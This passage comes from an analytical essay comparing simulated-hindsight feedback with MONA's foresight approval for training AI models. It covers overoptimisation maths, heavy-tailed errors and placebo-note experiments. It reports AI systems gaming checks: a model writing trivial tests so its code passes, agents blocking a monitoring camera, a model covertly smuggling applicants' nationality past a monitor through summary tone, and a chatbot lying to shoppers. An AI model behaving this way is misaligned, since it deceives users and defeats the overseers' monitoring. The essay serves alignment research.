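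Ordinary use might hide the problem for a long time. If a model produces each of the 1,000 replies equally often, users will see the bad one about once in a thousand answers. But if the developer uses *best-of-n* selection, which means drawing $n$ replies and keeping the one with the highest score, the bad reply wins whenever it is drawn. That happens about 1% of the time with 10 draws, 9.5% with 100 and 63% with 1,000, even though nothing has changed or influenced the simulator.

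Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved a general version. They used the standard measure of a scorer's error, which is the average squared error on outputs that the original model tends to produce. In the worst case, the loss from best-of-n selection grows roughly with the square root of $n$ times that error, so going from 10 draws to 1,000 can make the loss ten times larger. They also showed that no selection method avoids the problem entirely when good answers are rare under the original model. They propose a more cautious method whose guarantee is close to the best achievable and doesn't weaken as $n$ grows. These worst-case results show how large the loss can be when the average error is small, but not how often such losses occur.

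In practice, a developer checks the simulator on one set of outputs, but training then moves the policy to another. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) illustrates this with traffic. In ordinary driving, a higher average speed went with shorter commutes, but a policy optimised for average speed did worse on the true objective than typical human drivers. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) bounds the loss from training on an imperfect judge by combining the judge's error on the checked outputs with a measure of how well those outputs cover the ones training might reach. The error term is a variance, so a constant error adds nothing to the bound. A simulator that overrated every outcome by 0.3 would still rank the outputs correctly.

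### What a better simulator is worth

Worst cases can make any imperfect simulator look useless, so it helps to work out an ordinary one. Suppose the true values of possible replies follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and spread (standard deviation) $\sigma_V$. Suppose the scores are also normal and have correlation $\rho$ with the true values. A reply whose score is $k$ standard deviations above average then has an expected true value of $\mu + \rho\,\sigma_V k$. Best-of-n selection keeps the highest of $n$ scores, so the expected true value of its pick is

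$$\mathbb{E}[V(\hat{y})] = \mu + \rho\,\sigma_V M_n$$

where $M_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ independent standard normal variables. It is 1.54 for $n = 10$, 2.51 for $n = 100$ and 3.24 for $n = 1{,}000$. For a perfect scorer, with $\rho = 1$, this matches a result in *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), which also gives $\sqrt{2 \log n}$ as an upper limit on $M_n$. That is why a hundredfold increase in candidates only about doubles the gain.

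The table compares a rater whose scores correlate with true value at 0.3 and a simulator whose scores correlate at 0.6. Both figures are illustrative. Gains are measured relative to a randomly chosen reply, in units of $\sigma_V$.

| Candidates | Rater (0.3) | Simulator (0.6) | Perfect scorer (1.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 1.50 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.97 | 1.94 | 3.24 |

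These assumptions strongly favor simulation. Doubling the correlation with true value doubles the gain at every $n$, and the simulator choosing among 10 replies does almost as well as the rater choosing among 1,000. The simulator is still often wrong, because a correlation of 0.6 leaves 64% of the variance in true value unexplained. But choosing among more replies never lowers the expected true value of the chosen reply, and the simulator improves on the rater as long as its correlation with true value is higher.

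The scores will still mislead anyone who takes them literally. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) showed that the option with the highest estimate should on average turn out worse than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased, because selection favours options whose estimates are too high by chance. In their example with three equally good options, the expected shortfall is 0.85 standard deviations of the estimation error. It shrinks slowly as the options differ more. According to Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction of a mistake in their original simulation, the shortfall is still 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart, although the best option then has the highest estimate 73% of the time.

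The effect grows with the number of candidates. Suppose the simulator's score is the true value plus unrelated noise, and the two have a correlation of 0.6. The highest-scoring of 1,000 candidates would then have a score about 5.4 standard deviations of true value above average, but its true value would be only about 1.9 above average. The trained policy would still make users' lives moderately better, but by much less than a developer would expect from reading its simulated outcomes.

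Smith and Winkler recommend Bayesian adjustment, which pulls each estimate towards a prior expectation, and pulls hardest on the least reliable estimates. If all the estimates are equally reliable, this corrects the developer's expectations without changing the pick. If reliability varies, the pick can change. Suppose the simulator scores staying put at 0.5 with a reliability of 0.9, and moving to Leeds at 0.9 with a reliability of 0.3. With a prior of 0, the adjusted values are 0.45 and 0.27, so staying put now scores higher. To make this adjustment, someone has to know the reliabilities.

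The normal model is a simplification, but it has some empirical support. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) treated a 70B reward model as the truth and trained much smaller reward models on up to 300,000 of its comparisons. The resulting gains grew much as they would if one were choosing among independent normal variables on noisy evidence. The pattern persisted when random noise reversed 33.6% of the preferences, though the fit was slightly looser.

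If the trained model cannot influence the simulator's errors, that is reassuring about random ones, which tend to cancel as comparisons accumulate. But a blind spot in the simulator causes the same error in every comparison it affects, so collecting more comparisons only trains the policy to match the blind spot more precisely.

### When a few errors are very large

The calculation also changes if the simulator is usually close but occasionally makes very large errors. An error distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of an error above $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential as $x$ grows. Suppose true values are normal with a standard deviation of 1, and a simulator adds an unrelated error that exceeds $x$ with probability $1/x^3$, for $x$ of 1 or more. Its scores correlate with true value at about 0.76, which is higher than the correlation for the simulator in the table.

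The reply this simulator picks from 10 candidates has an expected true value roughly 1.2 above average. That falls to about 0.9 with 100 candidates and about 0.4 with 1,000, less than half of what the rater at 0.3 achieves. One error in 1,000 exceeds 10, while the best of 1,000 true values is typically a little above 3. The winning reply is therefore usually the one with the largest error, and its true value is close to that of a reply picked at random.

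*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if errors are independent of true value and have sufficiently heavier tails, the gain in true value from keeping only outputs above a score threshold approaches zero as the threshold rises. If the errors are independent and light-tailed enough, and true value has no upper limit, raising the threshold increases true value without limit. The usual penalty for drifting from the original model doesn't fix the heavy-tailed case, because a policy can reach an arbitrarily high average score with almost no penalty by very rarely producing an enormously overrated output. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) likewise finds that whether pushing a measure too far is merely useless or actually harmful depends on the tail of the error.

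Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded reward prevents this kind of failure, so simulated hindsight has some protection if the evaluator converts each outcome into a bounded rating, such as 1 to 5. The protection is only partial. In the 1,000-reply example, the scale ran from −1 to 1 and the worst reply was still chosen. Bounding a reward also discards information when the real stakes are extreme, as Kwa and colleagues note about trading stocks. On a five-point scale, advice that loses someone a month's rent and advice that loses them their house may both get a 1.

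Some evidence suggests that heavy tails are not the main worry at present. Kwa and colleagues sampled scores from two open reward models, which score text directly and do not simulate consequences, and found them mostly consistent with light tails, though one test was ambiguous. But *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) found that optimising too hard against a reward model eventually hurts the true objective. Kwa and colleagues think this probably happens because errors are not independent of true value.

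The paper's example shows that slight dependence between error and true value is enough to limit what selection can achieve. True values follow a standard normal distribution. The scorer is exact for outputs with values below −1 or above 1, and adds mean-zero normal noise to the rest. It is unbiased at every level of true value, and its errors are light-tailed. Yet nearly all the highest scores go to mediocre outputs that received large positive noise, so no amount of selection lifts the expected true value above 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but the calculation gives 1, the top of the noisy band.) With independent noise of the same kind, there would be no ceiling. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) constructs a worse case, in which the largest errors occur at the lowest true values, so maximising the score minimises the true value.

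Career advice could easily resemble the first of these examples. A simulator can probably predict the results of staying in a familiar job much better than the results of an unusual plan. If unusual plans are mostly mediocre but their simulated outcomes vary widely, unusual plans will produce a disproportionate share of the best-looking outcomes.

### What independence buys

The table understates the value of preventing the policy from influencing the simulator, because it treats the rater's correlation of 0.3 as fixed. A policy that can influence the rater can reduce that correlation during training. In the study with 200 shoppers, immediate ratings correlated significantly with true utility for the hindsight-trained chatbot but not for the misleading one. A difference in significance doesn't prove that the correlations differ, but influence would produce this pattern. A world model that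 doesn't take the conversation as input can't lose accuracy in this way.

Independence also gives the policy fewer errors to choose from. If the world model's only input is what the shopper did, all conversations that end in the same purchase get the same simulated outcome. When a shopper can buy A, B, C or nothing, the simulator can be wrong about only four outcomes, even if the chatbot can describe the televisions in thousands of ways. The largest of four standard normal errors is 1.03 on average, compared with 3.24 for the largest of 1,000. This may partly explain why an imperfect world model did so well in the shop. The benefit shrinks as advice gives people more possible actions, and someone deciding about Leeds has far more than four.

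Neither benefit makes the simulator's predictions accurate. The trained model could not influence a world model that predicted the same outcome for every television, but those predictions would not correlate with true value.

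## Is a simulated outcome hindsight, or another forecaster's foresight?

A simulated outcome is a forecast made by a model instead of the person giving the rating. When a simulator describes someone's unhappy first year in Leeds, it is predicting the result of a move that has not happened, even if the description is in the past tense. *RLHS* formally calls what its method maximises "AI-expected hindsight value", which refers to an expectation.

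In the shop experiment, the world model could look the answer up in a listing, so "hindsight" is a fair name for its feedback. This made it easy to overlook that a simulated outcome can also be a forecast, as it would be for the year in Leeds, which has no listing to look up.

### What follows if it is a forecast

Liang and colleagues describe their remedy as "letting evaluators experience the downstream outcomes of each interaction". With career advice, evaluators would see only the simulator's predictions, so its developers would need the evidence that any forecaster needs, such as how often the career moves it predicts will succeed actually do. Liang and colleagues partly accept this, writing that a simple query to a world model may not capture cause and effect in long, multi-stage situations. They suggest simulations that adapt to the context and the user.

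Foresight feedback also rests on a forecast, so calling a simulated outcome "only a forecast" is a weak objection to it. Getting the forecast from a model that wasn't given the sales pitch can be sensible even if that model has no better information about televisions, just as a buyer might ask a friend who wasn't in the showroom.

But the model must have learned to forecast, and long-range forecasting is hard to teach for the same reason that advice is hard to rate. Redwood Research's *Recursive forecasting* illustrates this with a fictional model called Requiem. Its developers could reward it for accuracy only on questions that resolved within about a month. For longer-range questions, a reward model graded the answer straight away. Requiem could largely make good long-term predictions, but when asked for a three-month forecast, it produced reasoning that would score well with an immediate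 grader.

Requiem is a thought experiment, but developers who trained a simulator this way would reintroduce foresight feedback one step earlier. The simulator's account of the second year in Leeds would be the kind that graders had found plausible.

### The opposite advice

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) recommend almost the reverse of simulated hindsight. Developers would reward each step an AI takes according to the evaluator's foresight and keep observed consequences out of the reward.

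Their concern is with AI agents that act over many steps. They define multi-step reward hacking as an undesired strategy that earns a high total reward through at least two steps, each necessary and neither sufficient alone. An agent might first weaken a check on its work and later exploit the weakness. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages this because it chooses the action $a_i$ in state $s_i$ to maximise

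$$r(s_i, a_i) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j, a_j)\Big]$$

where $r$ is the reward at each step and $\gamma$ discounts later ones. Weakening the check earns credit for every later reward that it makes possible. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", replaces the sum with a judgement:

$$r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward. The approval term $r^A$ is the evaluator's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects, made without seeing what the policy does next. The policy can still learn to prepare for later steps, but training rewards the preparation only if it makes sense to the evaluator.

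Theorem 3.1 in *MONA* states the difference in terms of control incentives. A policy has a control incentive on a variable if it could score higher by setting that variable directly. When choosing $a_i$, an ordinary policy has this incentive on the current state and reward and on all later ones, while a MONA policy has it only on $s_i$, $r^I_i$ and $r^A_i$. The proof uses a causal diagram in which no later state or reward affects the MONA objective.

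A MONA policy can still influence the approval $r^A_i$. Farquhar and colleagues point out that it can gain by making a human rater think that an action will lead to desirable outcomes. *RLHS* was designed to prevent this failure. Farquhar and colleagues also say that MONA can't fix sycophancy when a single flattering answer earns the reward. The false claim about the 8K television also takes only a single answer, so a MONA policy could learn to make it from any evaluator who believed it.

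When the policy gives one answer and takes no further action, the sum in the ordinary objective is empty. The theorem then doesn't distinguish the two methods, which differ only in where the rating comes from. Most of the advice in the shop is close to this case.

### Tests that were too easy

MONA's main experiments involve a second step. In one, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, solved short programming problems in two steps. It first wrote ten test cases, which another language model scored from 0 to 1 for validity and correctness, but nobody checked whether the tests covered the whole problem. It then wrote the program, and its second reward depended on how many of its own tests the program passed.

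With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests that a poor program could pass, such as a set in which every test had the same answer. Rewards rose during training, but the programs did badly on a separate set of high-quality tests. Farquhar and colleagues trained the MONA version on the same rewards, without letting the second reward flow back to the test-writing step. It earned less measured reward but wrote better programs. The researchers ran each method with ten random seeds.

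This resembles the shop result, where satisfaction rose as utility fell, but here the fix was to remove information about later success from the first step's training. The test-writing score was foresight feedback, and it was incomplete because it ignored coverage.

The researchers had to make room for improvement by telling Gemini it was a "bad programmer" who should write incorrect solutions. They believe this subtly affected learning. MONA also did not prevent a single-step hack, since the model could write a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer.

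### How good does the foresight have to be?

Farquhar and colleagues varied the quality of the foresight in a small grid world. An agent scores 1 for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 for each step. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The grid has two boxes, so an agent that blocks the camera's view with one of them can score twice.

With accurate approval, an agent that optimised only its next step pushed one box in, as intended, while agents that optimised over a longer horizon learned to block the camera. When the researchers added random noise to the approval, the one-step agent became less reliable, and agents needed a longer horizon to do the task well as the noise increased. Even with large noise, they still found a horizon that gave strong performance without any blocking.

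So foresight can be useful even when it is inaccurate, as *RLHS* also found with a weak world model. But the noise here was random, so the result doesn't cover consistent errors, such as always underestimating the cost of moving house. At the highest noise levels, a longer horizon also lets some real consequences back into training, so the good results there don't come from pure MONA.

### When approval depended on outcomes

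The experiment that bears most directly on simulated hindsight used loan applications. Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based only on the rewritten version. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the "correct" decision, while the sign of the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time.

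Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model conveyed nationality through the tone of its summaries. One applicant earned \$61,468 a year and spent \$61,113. When the application described her as Welsh, a nationality the data favoured, the summary praised her "very low debt-to-income ratio". When the researchers changed only her nationality to English, it warned that her expenses left "very little disposable income". The monitor detected almost none of this, giving average penalties below 0.002 out of 1. With MONA, the model scored about as well as is possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality barely affected its performance.

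Farquhar and colleagues then changed how MONA's approval worked. Instead of asking a language model to rate the summary, they gave the summary to a frozen copy of the decision-maker, which accepted or rejected the applicant, and used the resulting reward as the approval. The model again learned to covertly convey nationality through sentiment, and the frozen copy acted on that sentiment.

*MONA* cites this as a concrete failure of hindsight feedback. Like the user model in *RLHS*, the frozen copy reads what the policy wrote and then acts, so the policy can steer the result through the copy, even though the copy never changes and doesn't cooperate on purpose.

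The result also depends on the scoring. In the loan experiment, the data rewarded decisions that used nationality, which the researchers wanted ignored. A perfectly accurate simulation of the scored outcome would have rewarded smuggling too. In the shop, a good outcome was a television that met the shopper's requirement, which is what the researchers wanted. The loan experiment is therefore strong evidence against rewarding outcomes when the score leaves out something that matters, but weaker evidence against simulated outcomes in general.

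### Would MONA allow a simulated outcome?

MONA's rule is that approval shouldn't depend on direct observations of what the agent's action led to. A simulated year in Leeds satisfies this rule if it's read literally, since nobody has observed the action's real results. Farquhar and colleagues even suggest that approval could draw on prediction markets or whole research projects, which are also forms of delegated foresight. But they rank simulation fairly low in safety among the ways of producing approval.

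| How the evaluator arrives at the approval | What Farquhar and colleagues expect |
|---|---|
| Predicts how they would finish the task themselves, and whether the step helps | Among the safest, but very restrictive |
| Predicts how useful the step will be if the AI carries on | Still quite safe, and often the right choice |
| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may foresee a high reward and not mention that it comes from a hack |
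| Finishes the task themselves in a simulator | The AI may nudge them into completing a hack |
| Lets the AI finish the task in a simulator | Close to ordinary reinforcement learning if the simulator is accurate |
| Lets the AI finish the task in reality | The same as ordinary reinforcement learning |

Simulated hindsight doesn't fit neatly into any one row. The world model is a delegated predictor, as in the third row, and the policy can nudge the simulated user, as in the fourth. CollabLLM belongs in the fifth because it lets the assistant continue the conversation with a simulated user.

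The fifth row contains the sharpest disagreement with *RLHS*. Liang and colleagues hold that a more accurate simulator can only help, because it brings the rating closer to the truth. Farquhar and colleagues think an inaccurate simulator offers some protection, which a perfect one would not, because a policy can't learn to exploit features of the real world that the simulator leaves out.

Both positions make sense given what each group assumes about the evaluator. An accurate simulator helps if the evaluator can recognise a bad outcome on seeing it. If some bad outcomes look good, though, it gives the policy more ways to find them. Suppose a model advises someone to turn down a job in Leeds, wait exactly eleven days and then phone a different department. No evaluator can see why, but the simulated career goes very well. *RLHS* would reward the advice. MONA would not, which would be a loss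 if the advice was as good as it looked. Farquhar and colleagues accept this loss. Their example is move 37 in the Go program AlphaGo's second game against the champion Lee Sedol. Top players took the move for a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant, and Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would struggle to produce one like it.

MONA's creators also wrote in 2025 that it was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time, and that developers should try better monitoring first. They proposed it for AI whose strategies people can't follow. *RLHS* deals with an AI shop assistant that lies about a television, and anyone who sees the listing can understand the lie. Much of the apparent conflict between the two approaches comes from this difference in the systems they address.

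### The paperclip advertisement

An older argument against rewarding hindsight is that people in the future may be satisfied because they have been manipulated. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) considers an AI that predicts what cameras will show after each possible action and picks the action whose footage people like best. Such an AI might tamper with the cameras. Most of the paper is about getting the predictor to reveal facts like this, but an appendix deals with a subtler problem.

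A person watches a ten-second advertisement chosen by a brilliant marketer to promote paperclips. Five years later, the person thinks paperclips are wonderful and spends much of their time making them. If the AI's reward depends on what this person now thinks of the outcome, showing the advertisement earns the AI a high reward, even though the cameras are working and nobody is lying.

Christiano and colleagues note that the person could look back over those five years and find nothing wrong. Their proposed test relies on what the person would have thought before watching the advertisement, when they had no strong preference among the many they might have seen. In almost all of those futures, they would regard a life of making paperclips as bad, and only the version who saw this one advertisement disagrees. That makes the approval suspect even if nobody can explain how the advertisement worked.

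The test can go wrong. Christiano and colleagues give the example that people can safely breathe only a narrow range of atmospheres. If most possible atmospheres slowly drove people mad, the verdict common to most futures would come from people who had gone mad. Christiano and colleagues suggest a presumption in favour of conditions like those to which people are adapted.

Their more general remedy is to have a future judged by someone who doesn't live in it. The AI then gains nothing by making that future's inhabitants easy to please.

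Simulated hindsight can satisfy this condition, but the version in *RLHS* doesn't, because the shopper who talked to the chatbot also gives the rating. Suppose the shopper wants an 8K TV, and the chatbot says that nobody can tell 8K from 4K on a screen that size. The world model correctly simulates a 4K picture, but the shopper no longer minds. The chatbot has changed what the shopper wants, so an accurate outcome doesn't expose the problem. A separate evaluator who knew the original requirement and hadn't read the sales talk would still mark the purchase as a failure.

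Uesato developed the point in a post on foresight evaluations, arguing that feedback can look like foresight and still depend on hindsight in two similar ways. An evaluator may find a predicted future so unfamiliar that they just ask whether the people in it seem happy. Or the prediction may consist mainly of reports those people wrote, which leaves the evaluator little else to judge. A simulator that ends its story with "a year later, she was grateful for the advice" makes both more likely. A description of her rent, working hours and friendships would give the evaluator more to judge independently.

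A reply to Uesato calls the scheme "our proposal", so it evidently came from an *Eliciting latent knowledge* author. The writer agreed that deferring to future people brings the manipulation problem back, and that realistic futures are too complicated for people today to judge, but disagreed about how hard good foresight has to be. On this view, people in 2022 need only judge whether 2023 is going well enough to trust the people living in it, who can then judge 2024, and so on to 2030. The writer called this "a bit scary" but no worse than how people already plan their lives.

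For the Leeds decision, this suggests simulating the next few months and asking whether the person would still be well placed to decide what to do next. The horizon theorem in *RLHS* instead supports simulating far enough ahead to capture nearly all of the consequences. With a chain of short-term judgements, no evaluator has to assess a distant life, but someone still has to forecast what each later judge would say.

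### Judging the result

Even with a perfect simulator, the evaluator has to decide whether the result is good. This was easy in the shop, because the television either met the requirement or didn't. It is harder to judge a simulated year in Leeds, which might bring a higher salary but also a longer commute and fewer evenings with friends.

The evaluator also has to decide how much credit the advice deserves, because the outcome doesn't always reflect the quality of the advice. People tend to let the outcome affect how they judge a decision, which is called outcome bias. Baron and Hershey showed in 1988 that people think better of the same medical decision when the patient does well, even if they know what the doctor knew at the time.

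Learning the outcome can change ratings a lot. In the study with 200 shoppers, the standard deviation of ratings for the chatbot trained on immediate feedback grew from 0.94 to 1.55 points once buyers learned whether their purchase met the requirement. The change in ratings was mostly reasonable, because the outcome exposed a false claim. An unhappy year in Leeds, by contrast, wouldn't show that the adviser had lied or been careless.

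Llama-3.1-70B produced the training ratings, so any outcome bias it had would have affected every comparison. The study that compared its preferences with people's doesn't test for this bias, because participants apparently judged the stores without seeing an outcome.

Outcome bias does less damage than one might expect if raters give scores. Suppose staying put is worth 0, and moving to Leeds is worth 0.2 with probability 0.7 and −1 with probability 0.3. Moving has an expected value of $0.14 - 0.3 = -0.16$, so it is worse than staying. Suppose the simulator gets these probabilities right and describes one outcome at a time. A rater who ignores the odds and scores each outcome at its true value will still give moving an average score of about −0.16 over many ratings, so training will discourage it.

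*RLHS*, however, trains on comparisons. In seven cases out of ten, the simulated move goes slightly better than staying, so a rater who always prefers the better outcome will choose it. The choice shows which outcome was better but not by how much, so each of the three disasters counts no more than a mild success, and training favours moving even though it is a bad bet.

A less reliable rater would do better here. Under the standard formula for a rater's choices, a rater with $\beta = 1$ picks the move in about 47% of comparisons, so it correctly rejects the move more often than not. A rater with $\beta = 10$ picks it in 62%. The choices at $\beta = 1$ are noisier, but they reflect the size of the loss.

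Real hindsight has the same flaw, since each person lives through only one outcome. A simulator can produce many, so the evaluator could read ten simulations of a year in Leeds and weigh the three or so disasters against the seven or so mild successes before choosing.

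## When does a simulation tell the evaluator something new?

A simulation improves a rating only if it contains information that helps predict true utility and that the evaluator isn't already using. Simulating ten years instead of one gives the evaluator more to read, but it may not add any such information. A mediocre simulator that supplies the one fact the evaluator missed can help more than an accurate one that only repeats what the evaluator had already taken into account.

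### A story made from what the evaluator knows

Write $I$ for everything the evaluator knows when rating an answer, $V$ for the answer's true utility and $S$ for the simulated outcome. Suppose the simulator works only from $I$, plus the random draws that a language model makes when it generates text. Those draws have nothing to do with how the user's life will go, so

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid I, S] = \mathbb{E}[V \mid I]$$

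An ideal evaluator, who draws every correct conclusion from $I$, would therefore give the same rating before and after reading the story. The story might describe the flat in Leeds, the new manager and the train home at Christmas, but each detail would either follow from $I$ or be made up.

Real evaluators fall well short of this. A rater may know the salary on offer, the rent in Leeds and the cost of travelling back every weekend to see a parent, but never subtract the rent and travel from the salary. A simulation that does the subtraction contains no information outside $I$, but it still improves the rating. The condition therefore refers to what the evaluator uses, not what they know.

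The standard formula for combining two forecasts shows how much a simulation can add. Let the evaluator's own forecast correlate with true utility at $\rho_E$, the simulator's at $\rho_S$, and the two forecasts with each other at $c$. The best weighted combination then correlates with true utility at

$$R = \sqrt{\frac{\rho_E^2 + \rho_S^2 - 2\rho_E\,\rho_S\,c}{1 - c^2}}$$

When a good rater has $\rho_E = 0.6$, a much weaker simulator with $\rho_S = 0.3$ still helps if their forecasts are uncorrelated, raising $R$ to 0.67. If their forecasts correlate at 0.5, $R$ is exactly 0.6 and the simulator adds nothing, because the rater's forecast already contains all of the simulator's useful information.

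The formula assumes that the evaluator gives each forecast its proper weight. If the evaluator relies only on the simulated outcome and drops their own forecast, the correlation falls from 0.6 to 0.3. To help, a simulator only has to add something the evaluator wasn't using, unless it replaces the evaluator's forecast, in which case it has to be better than the evaluator.

Forecasting contests show how hard this condition can be to meet. ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI forecasters with people, includes questions where forecasters can see the current prediction market price. According to *The copier line*, 442 of 527 forecasters scored worse than the price they saw, and none demonstrably beat it. Many of them would still have impressed someone who didn't have the price. A forecast that scores worse than the price might still improve on it when the two are combined, as the weak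 simulator did above. But anyone who already had the price would want evidence of that before paying for the forecast.

### What a simulator could add

The simplest thing a simulation can add is a fact, such as the television's listing in the shop. Even an ideal evaluator would gain from the listing, since it lies outside $I$. A simulator for career advice could look up rents, train times and the employer's accounts, but not what the new manager is like.

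General knowledge of a subject can also help. A language model has been trained on far more text about pension transfers or repayment clauses than most raters have read, so its account of the first year may include a bill that the rater would not have thought of. How much this adds depends on the rater, and an employment lawyer judging the same advice would probably learn little.

A simulator can also work through cases that someone with forty conversations to rate won't, such as what happens if the landlord raises the rent and the probation period goes badly. It can cover that case and dozens of others for a few pence.

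Oddly, a simulator can also help by having less information than the evaluator, if it hasn't seen the assistant's sales pitch. A shopper who believed the pitch could gain a lot from the simulation, while an ideal evaluator would already have discounted the pitch and would gain nothing. But when the advice is personal, a simulator that hasn't seen the conversation can miss relevant facts. If the user mentioned that her father is ill, for example, the simulator will leave him out when it simulates her year in Leeds.

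It is hard to tell from reading a simulation whether it contains any of these things, because a fluent retelling of the evaluator's own beliefs would look much the same.

### A test with placebo notes

*Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (Chen and Chen, 2026) separates the two using ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent does household chores, such as putting a clean mug in the coffee machine. The game follows fixed rules, so a planning program can work out the best next action in any situation. Chen and Chen collected 1,590 decisions, each with four candidate actions. One was the planner's choice, two were other possible actions, and one was impossible at that moment, such as taking an object from a cupboard the agent had already left. Random choice would be right about 26% of the time.

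A language model rated each action from 1 to 9, and the agent took the highest-rated one. Chen and Chen varied only the short note that the model read beside each action. A *self-simulation* note contained the same model's earlier prediction of what the game would display after the action. Other notes gave the true result or served as placebos. The table shows the accuracy of three open models without notes, then the change in percentage points from each kind of note.

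| Note beside each action | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7% | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| Neutral filler of the same length | −1.1 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| The action's purpose, with no predicted result | +1.9 | +1.0 | +1.8 |
| Self-simulation | −1.2 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| Self-simulations swapped among the actions | −5.2 | −7.1 | −8.2 |
| True result | +11.0 | +8.4 | +8.1 |
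| True results swapped among the actions | −11.5 | −10.8 | −11.1 |

The true results helped and the swapped notes hurt, so the models were using what they read. The models' own simulations made no difference because they either contained mistakes or added nothing the ratings didn't already reflect.

The mistakes that mattered were about whether an action was possible. Llama described 86% of the impossible actions as successes. In one game, it was standing at a garbage can where it had just seen the CD it needed. It simulated going to the garbage can again and predicted that it would arrive and find the CD, when the game would have replied "Nothing happens." Its rating for this pointless move rose from 6.82 to 7.47, above the 7.34 it had given to picking up the CD.

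Qwen and Gemma made this error with only about a quarter of the impossible actions. But their simulations predicted an action's failure more often when the prediction wasn't needed, because their ratings without notes had already put that action last. They predicted the failure more than 80% of the time in those decisions and 62% of the time in the others.

Simulations from a model with different knowledge should then do better, and Qwen's did raise Llama's accuracy by 5.0 points. They lowered Gemma's by 1.0, which fits the explanation, since Gemma was about as good as Qwen at judging what was possible. Llama's simulations lowered Qwen's accuracy by 3.3 points and Gemma's by 2.5. A bad simulation would do no harm if it were weighted properly, so the stronger models must have given Llama's optimistic simulations more weight than their own better judgement. The weak world model in the shop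 did not do similar harm, probably because it gave the evaluator a listing that the evaluator couldn't otherwise see.

A model can't learn some things by thinking about them. It may have sensible beliefs about where people keep their watches, but it has to open a drawer to see what is in it. In 572 of the decisions, the best action was to look somewhere new. True results raised accuracy on these decisions by 18 to 21 points, while self-simulations changed it by between −3.0 and +2.1 points.

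### Why the same notes helped over whole games

Chen and Chen also had Qwen and Gemma play 134 complete games of up to 40 steps, and here self-simulation did help. Qwen won 81.3% of games when it rated actions without notes, 90.3% with its own simulations and 88.8% with true results. The gap between its own simulations and true results is two games.

The simulations were still inaccurate. When Qwen followed one that placed the target object somewhere new, the object was there 32% of the time, about twice the success rate of first visits without notes.

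The difference was the amount of history Qwen had to keep track of. In one game it had to find a watch. Without notes, it searched shelves 1 to 12, opened two cabinets and a safe, then searched the same shelves again and ran out of steps. With simulations, it found the watch in a drawer and finished in 16 steps, even though it had not predicted a watch in that drawer. The simulations had directed it to likelier places. They had also kept it away from shelves it had already searched, because simulating a return visit repeated what it had seen there the first time.

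Qwen's success rate was 87.3% when it was given notes that repeated what the agent had last seen at each place, without predicting anything. These notes produced two thirds of the gain from simulation. They did have to be paired with the right action, since swapping the simulations between actions cut success to 76.1%. Qwen was thus a limited evaluator in the sense described above, because it often failed to use information already in its history when choosing an action.

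Simulation raised Gemma's win rate from 70.9% to 76.9%, but this only made up for the harm done by the rating step. Gemma won 77.6% of games when it took its first choice of action without rating anything.

Qwen's result suggests that, when a rater is judging advice, a simulated year in Leeds could help by reminding the rater of the repayment clause in the ninth paragraph. A plain summary of the relevant facts might help nearly as much and would not add invented facts.

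The study's setting is narrow. ALFWorld is a single game with fixed rules, the notes looked only one step ahead, and the largest model had 31 billion parameters. Every decision also included an impossible action, which made the ability to spot one unusually valuable. Larger models that simulate several steps might discover things that their immediate ratings miss. But the study shows that a simulation can be fluent, specific and influential while adding no information, so placebo notes are a sensible control in tests of simulated hindsight.

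### How far patience goes

Patience is the easiest of the four advantages to calculate. Suppose some advice yields +1 with probability 0.9 and −5 with probability 0.1. Its mean is $0.9 - 0.5 = 0.4$, so an alternative that always yields 0.5 is better. An evaluator reads *rollouts*, which are separate simulations of what happens if the user takes the advice, and compares their average with 0.5.

With an accurate simulator, one rollout misses the bad case 90% of the time. Ten rollouts all miss it 35% of the time, and thirty all miss it 4% of the time.

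However, seeing the bad case at least once isn't always enough. With ten rollouts, one bad case lowers the average to 0.4, and the evaluator rightly rejects the advice. With thirty, one bad case leaves the average at 0.8, and three are needed to bring the average below 0.5. An accurate simulator has a 41% chance of producing fewer than three bad cases in thirty rollouts.

| Rollouts | Accurate simulator shows no bad case | Accurate simulator's average favours the worse option | Same, if the simulator puts the bad case at 1% |
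|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 99% |
| 10 | 35% | 35% | 90% |
| 30 | 4% | 41% | 99.7% |
| 100 | Under 0.01% | 32% | Over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | Under 0.01% | 4% | Over 99.9% |

The third column falls slowly because the two options differ by only 0.1 on average, while a good outcome and a bad one differ by 6. Comparing close options when disasters are rare takes hundreds of rollouts, which a model could read but few human raters would.

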